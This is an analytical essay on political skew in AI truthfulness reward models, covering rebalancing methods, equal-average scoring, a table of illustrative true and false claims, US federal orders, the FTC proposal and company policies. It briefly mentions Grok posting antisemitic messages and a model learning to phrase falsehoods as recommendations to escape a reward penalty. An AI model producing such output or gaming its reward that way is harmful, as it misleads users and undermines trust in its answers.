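Keeping the whole skew makes sense only if all of it comes from penalizing false or poorly supported statements. Otherwise, the reward also penalizes true claims that sound right-wing. For example, someone who asks how nuclear power's death toll compares with coal's might get a vaguer answer because the accurate one resembles a conservative talking point.

A political slant also reduces trust. Westwood, Hall and Grimmer found that users perceived a left slant in popular models and trusted neutral answers more. That distrust could spread from values to facts. Dellsén argues that an error on one topic can be a good reason to doubt a source on another, and this applies to chatbots too. A conservative who notices that a chatbot always argues against the death penalty has some reason to doubt what it says about vaccines, even though it is right about them.

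Hall told the Stanford Graduate School of Business that companies could measure users' perceptions and adjust their models accordingly. This would work well for questions of value, such as whether the death penalty is right, but on factual claims it would let users' perceptions determine the model's answer.

Removing the skew from policy statements only requires no assumption about which side errs more, because a recommendation's score should not depend on its supporters' record. A developer could add pairs of opposing recommendations to the training data and set the target at 50% for each instead of naming a winner. If the scores in a pair differ by d, the training penalty becomes:

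$$\tfrac{1}{2}\ln(1+e^{-d}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\ln(1+e^{d})$$

The penalty is lowest, at 0.693, when the scores tie. It rises to 0.700 at a gap of 0.232, the average lean that Fulay and colleagues found on labour unions, and to 1.127 at a gap of two points. Training would therefore push hardest to reduce the largest gaps.

The risk to accuracy comes from sentences that mix factual claims with recommendations, such as "We should abolish postal voting, because it decided the 2020 election for the Democrats". If the developer treated that whole sentence as policy, the reward would not penalise its false premise. A language model trained on this reward could learn to phrase falsehoods as recommendations. *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, includes the suggestion that a model should explicitly separate empirical claims from value judgements instead of vaguely presenting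 both sides. A reward could make the same separation by scoring only the premise about postal voting.

This would spare conservatives the penalty that is hardest to defend. False claims popular on the right would still score low, and some conservatives would see that as bias.

### Rebalancing the claims

Rebalancing changes the training data so that a claim's political direction no longer predicts its label. Suppose an archive contains 300 true and 100 false claims that suit the left, and 100 true and 300 false claims that suit the right. A developer could keep 100 claims from each of these four groups, which would discard half the archive. It could also keep every claim and count those in the two smaller groups three times, but any labelling mistake in those groups would also count three times.

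Balancing the training claims stops the reward model from judging a claim by its side's record. Using that record improves its predictions only slightly anyway. In the earlier example with error rates of 15% and 30%, it reduced the average squared error by about 3%. Balancing doesn't assume that the two sides are equally accurate, since every label stays the same. The reward model could still give one side a lower average score on real claims if more of that side's claims were false.

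The developer could publish the number of true and false claims that suit each party, so the disfavoured side could check the dataset's balance. Conservatives might still object to individual labels, but they could see that the developer had not filled the dataset with right-wing myths.

Rebalancing would not have helped in the MIT experiment, because the researchers had already removed the few political claims they found. A developer in that position would have to add balanced political claims, and might need a great many, since Christian and colleagues needed a lot of data to reduce a difference inherited from pretraining.

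### The price of equal averages

Adjusting truthfulness scores until the two political sides' averages match is fair only if their claims are equally accurate. The evidence that both sides are about equally biased does not establish this.

The claims below are invented for illustration and are not evidence of either side's real error rate. One left-wing claim and two right-wing claims are false. An accurate reward gives 1 for a true claim and 0 for a false one. The last two columns show the smallest changes that would make the two sides' average rewards equal.

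| Claim | Suits | True? | Accurate reward | Raise the right | Lower the left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human activity is warming the planet | Left | Yes | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| The US has a higher rate of gun deaths than Canada | Left | Yes | 1 | 1 | **0** |
| The US spends more per person on health care than Canada | Left | Yes | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| American women earn less on average than American men | Left | Yes | 1 | 1 | 1 |
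| A nuclear power station can explode like an atomic bomb | Left | No | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Nuclear power causes far fewer deaths per unit of electricity than coal | Right | Yes | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Handguns kill more Americans than rifles do | Right | Yes | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| The top 1% of earners pay over a quarter of federal income tax | Right | Yes | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Volcanoes emit more carbon dioxide than people do | Right | No | 0 | **1** | 0 |
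| Fraud decided the 2020 presidential election | Right | No | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| *Average, left* | | | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| *Average, right* | | | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.6 |

To equalise the averages, the developer must either reward the volcano myth or penalise a true statement about gun deaths. Changing the rewards for other claims instead would still mean rewarding a false claim or penalising a true one.

Scores between 0 and 1 only divide the error into smaller amounts. In the earlier formula, the skew equals D (f_right − f_left) + b, where D is the number of points a claim loses for being false. If the error rates f_right and f_left differ, the skew can be zero in only two ways. One is to set D and b to zero, so that the reward no longer favors true claims over false ones. The other is to make b negative, which gives right-leaning claims a bonus over equally true left-leaning ones. With these ten claims,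 the bonus is 0.2 points.

That bonus would change what a chatbot writes. Suppose a language model is equally likely to say that people or volcanoes emit more carbon dioxide, and training uses β = 4. Training cuts the false answer's share to 1.8% with the accurate reward, but only to 3.9% with the bonus. On a question where the true answer suits the right, the bonus lowers the false answer's share from 1.8% to 0.8%. If both kinds of question are equally common, the overall share of false answers rises from 1.8% to 2.4%. When both answers are true, the bonus leads the model to give the right-leaning one 69% of the time.

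A company that admitted to adding points by party to equalize average scores would give everyone a reason to doubt its answers. Conservatives might welcome the equal averages at first, but those who wanted to know whether a claim was true would have the same doubt, because the claim might only have received the extra points.

### What the federal government requires when it buys AI

In July 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025), which tells agencies to buy only language models developed according to two principles. The first requires models to be "truthful in responding to user prompts seeking factual information or analysis" and to acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. The second, ideological neutrality, calls for "neutral, nonpartisan tools" that do not manipulate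 responses in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion).

These principles are compatible if neutrality applies to values and to the handling of evidence, but they conflict if it means that both parties' claims must score equally well. The order does not require equal scores, and rewarding one side's falsehoods would be hard to reconcile with the first principle.

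Under the order, developers also must not "intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments" unless the user prompts those judgments or can readily see them. A skew that appears after training on facts about the ozone layer is presumably unintentional. The order does not specify whether the skew becomes intentional once a developer measures it and decides to keep it.

Deciding what counts as ideology is harder. The order lists "unconscious bias" and "systemic racism" among the concepts that DEI incorporates. Both terms can carry political judgements, but they also raise factual questions. For example, researchers can test whether employers reply less often to applications with typically Black names by sending out applications that are otherwise identical. A developer who penalised the findings for their vocabulary would break the order's first principle while trying to follow its second.

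The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees federal purchasing policy, issued guidance on the order in December 2025. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, by OMB director Russell Vought (2025), repeats both principles but drops the words "such as DEI" from the second, so that principle reads more symmetrically. The guidance gave agencies until March 11, 2026 to update their procurement policies and expires after two years unless OMB extends it. It exempts national security systems but encourages agencies to follow it for those systems where practicable.

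The guidance sets no maximum skew. Agencies must ask sellers for an acceptable use policy, a summary document about the model, system or data, resources for users, and a way to report outputs that violate the principles. If an agency needs more, it can ask about training that affects factual accuracy, which seems to cover a truthfulness reward. It can also ask for the results of bias tests, such as tests that use pairs of political prompts, though these measure even treatment rather than accuracy.

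If a seller refuses to correct a violation, the agency can end the contract, and under the order the seller must then pay to shut the system down. However, sellers can meet the order's transparency requirement for ideological judgements by disclosing system prompts, specifications or evaluations. In Lawfare, Hickok (2026) criticises the guidance for allowing sellers to evaluate themselves and for weak scrutiny of existing contracts. Self-evaluation matters because a single model's measured lean can change several-fold depending on the questions and instructions.

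### State laws and the FTC's proposal

On the day OMB issued its guidance, Trump signed another order, aimed at state regulation. *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025) directs the Commerce Department to identify state laws that "require AI models to alter their truthful outputs". Its example is a Colorado law against algorithmic discrimination, which the order says "may even force AI models to produce false results".

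The same complaint could apply to equal averages. If a model accurately predicts which borrowers will default, and default rates differ between two groups, equalising the groups' average predictions would require changing some accurate ones. The order said only that Colorado's law might require something like this. The law covered decisions such as loans and jobs, not political statements, and Colorado has since revised it, according to Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026).

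The December order also directed the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, to explain when federal law overrides such state laws. In July 2026 the agency published its *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) as a proposal and invited comments until the end of the month.

The FTC's proposal relies on the federal ban on deceptive business practices. The FTC (2026) argues that consumers expect accuracy and objectivity, so a company that distorts its system's outputs for undisclosed ideological aims could be deceiving them. By that reasoning, a secret bonus for right-leaning claims would be as suspect as a secret penalty on them, but a disclosed bonus might be acceptable. The law firm Steptoe notes in *FTC Proposes Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy Under State AI Laws* that one passage would let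 companies comply by stating prominently and persistently that a system puts something else, such as a state law, ahead of accuracy.

Critics object to the government's role. Writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, Noble and Tsukayama (2026) argue in *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal* that the government may not make itself the arbiter of truth. The International Center for Law & Economics adds that the proposal largely avoids the question of when the First Amendment protects a chatbot's output. To the center, the proposal's focus on "ideologically motivated distortions" suggests that the FTC is concerned with more than false marketing.

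These objections seem strongest where the facts are in dispute. To show that a company suppressed a truthful output, the FTC would first have to decide which output was true. That is hard for claims about how a minimum wage affects jobs, though easy for claims about volcanoes. Enforcing the promises a company has made would be safer. For instance, the FTC could check whether a company that advertises no political adjustments secretly makes them.

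### What the companies say they want

OpenAI sets out its aims in the *Model Spec* (2025), a public rulebook for its models. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* summarises one of the rulebook's principles, "Seek the truth together", as helping users make their own decisions without steering them with an agenda. An early 2025 version, quoted in TechRadar's *OpenAI just updated its 187-page rulebook*, calls for factual accuracy and for "fairly representing significant viewpoints from reliable sources". The requirement for reliable sources gives the model a reason not to present a hoax as one of two respectable opinions.

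OpenAI's test for political bias makes a similar division. It faults one-sided coverage only where several legitimate viewpoints exist and the user has not asked for one side. It faults a model for dismissing a user's view only if the model goes beyond factual disagreement. A model may match the user's tone, but its factual grounding should stay the same however slanted the question is. A reward that checks facts one at a time would miss bias from framing or selective evidence, which OpenAI notes can occur even when each fact in an answer is correct.

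In its constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, Anthropic asks the model to give balanced information on political questions and to be reticent about its own opinions on divisive ones. This reticence applies mainly to questions on which informed people disagree because their values differ or the evidence is ambiguous. Where the evidence is clear, Anthropic wants Claude to say so plainly, even if some people dislike the answer.

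Google's overview of its Gemini app describes a similar default of offering several perspectives on subjective topics unless the user asks for a particular one. When Meta announced Llama 4 in April 2025, it said that leading language models had historically leaned left because of the training data available on the internet. Meta's stated goal was to remove bias and have Llama understand and articulate both sides of a contentious issue. That goal does not specify what the model should do when one side has the facts wrong.

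xAI puts more emphasis on resisting political taboos. In July 2025 its public instructions for Grok told the chatbot not to shy away from politically incorrect claims that were well substantiated. The company withdrew that line the same month, after Grok had posted antisemitic messages. Taken literally, the instruction set a reasonable standard of evidence, but it singled out claims by their political flavour. "Report well-substantiated claims, whoever dislikes them" would have set the same standard without telling the model which kind of claim to look for.

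These policies are closest to removing the skew only from policy statements, since most of them treat settled facts differently from disputes over values. None of them commits a company to equal average scores. But they describe how chatbots should behave, so a company could sincerely follow them and still train with a reward model that nobody had tested for political skew.

### How far neutrality should go

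The best argument for a neutral standard is legitimacy, because a few companies' reward models shape answers for people of every party, who never agreed to let those companies settle their moral disputes. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* makes a related argument that having models judge what is good for society, instead of following instructions, would put the company in the position of "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". This is a strong reason not to reward one side's view of abortion or the death penalty, but a much weaker reason to stay neutral on factual questions such as how volcanoes affect the climate, because users who disagree about the right climate policy still need the same facts to choose one.

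Experts can also be wrong, and sometimes their errors favour one political side. In a survey that Kearl and colleagues published in 1979, about 90% of American economists agreed, some with reservations, that a minimum wage increases unemployment among young and unskilled workers. Research since the 1990s has divided economists on this question. A truthfulness reward based on the 1979 consensus would have penalised left-leaning claims that many economists now take seriously.

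This is a reason for the reward to reflect uncertainty, but not for it to treat all claims alike. With an ordinary true or false label, the Bradley-Terry penalty keeps falling as the true answer's lead grows, so training keeps pushing the lead wider. If the developer instead gives an answer a 95% chance of being the true one, the penalty is lowest at a lead of 2.94 points. At 60%, it is lowest at 0.41. Well-established findings would then earn a larger advantage than contested ones. Choosing the percentages is difficult because experts who share a mistaken assumption can agree almost unanimously. But even rough estimates would be better than treating every claim as certain or every dispute as a tie.

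Parties change their positions, as Republicans did on tariffs, and a reward tied to the old alignment then goes out of date. This is another argument for neutrality, but it also counts against requiring equal average rewards for both sides, because the developer must assign every claim to a side and update those assignments whenever a party shifts. Developers can avoid the problem by judging each claim by its evidence.

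Requiring equal averages would also reward a side for becoming less accurate. In the ten-claim example, the right received a bonus of 0.2 because two of its five claims were false. If a third became false, the bonus would have to rise to 0.4 to keep the averages equal, and the right's two true claims would gain a larger advantage over equally true claims from the left. A publisher who wanted chatbots to favour one side, whether right or left, could flood the internet with false claims from that side, provided that the developer counted them when setting the bonus.
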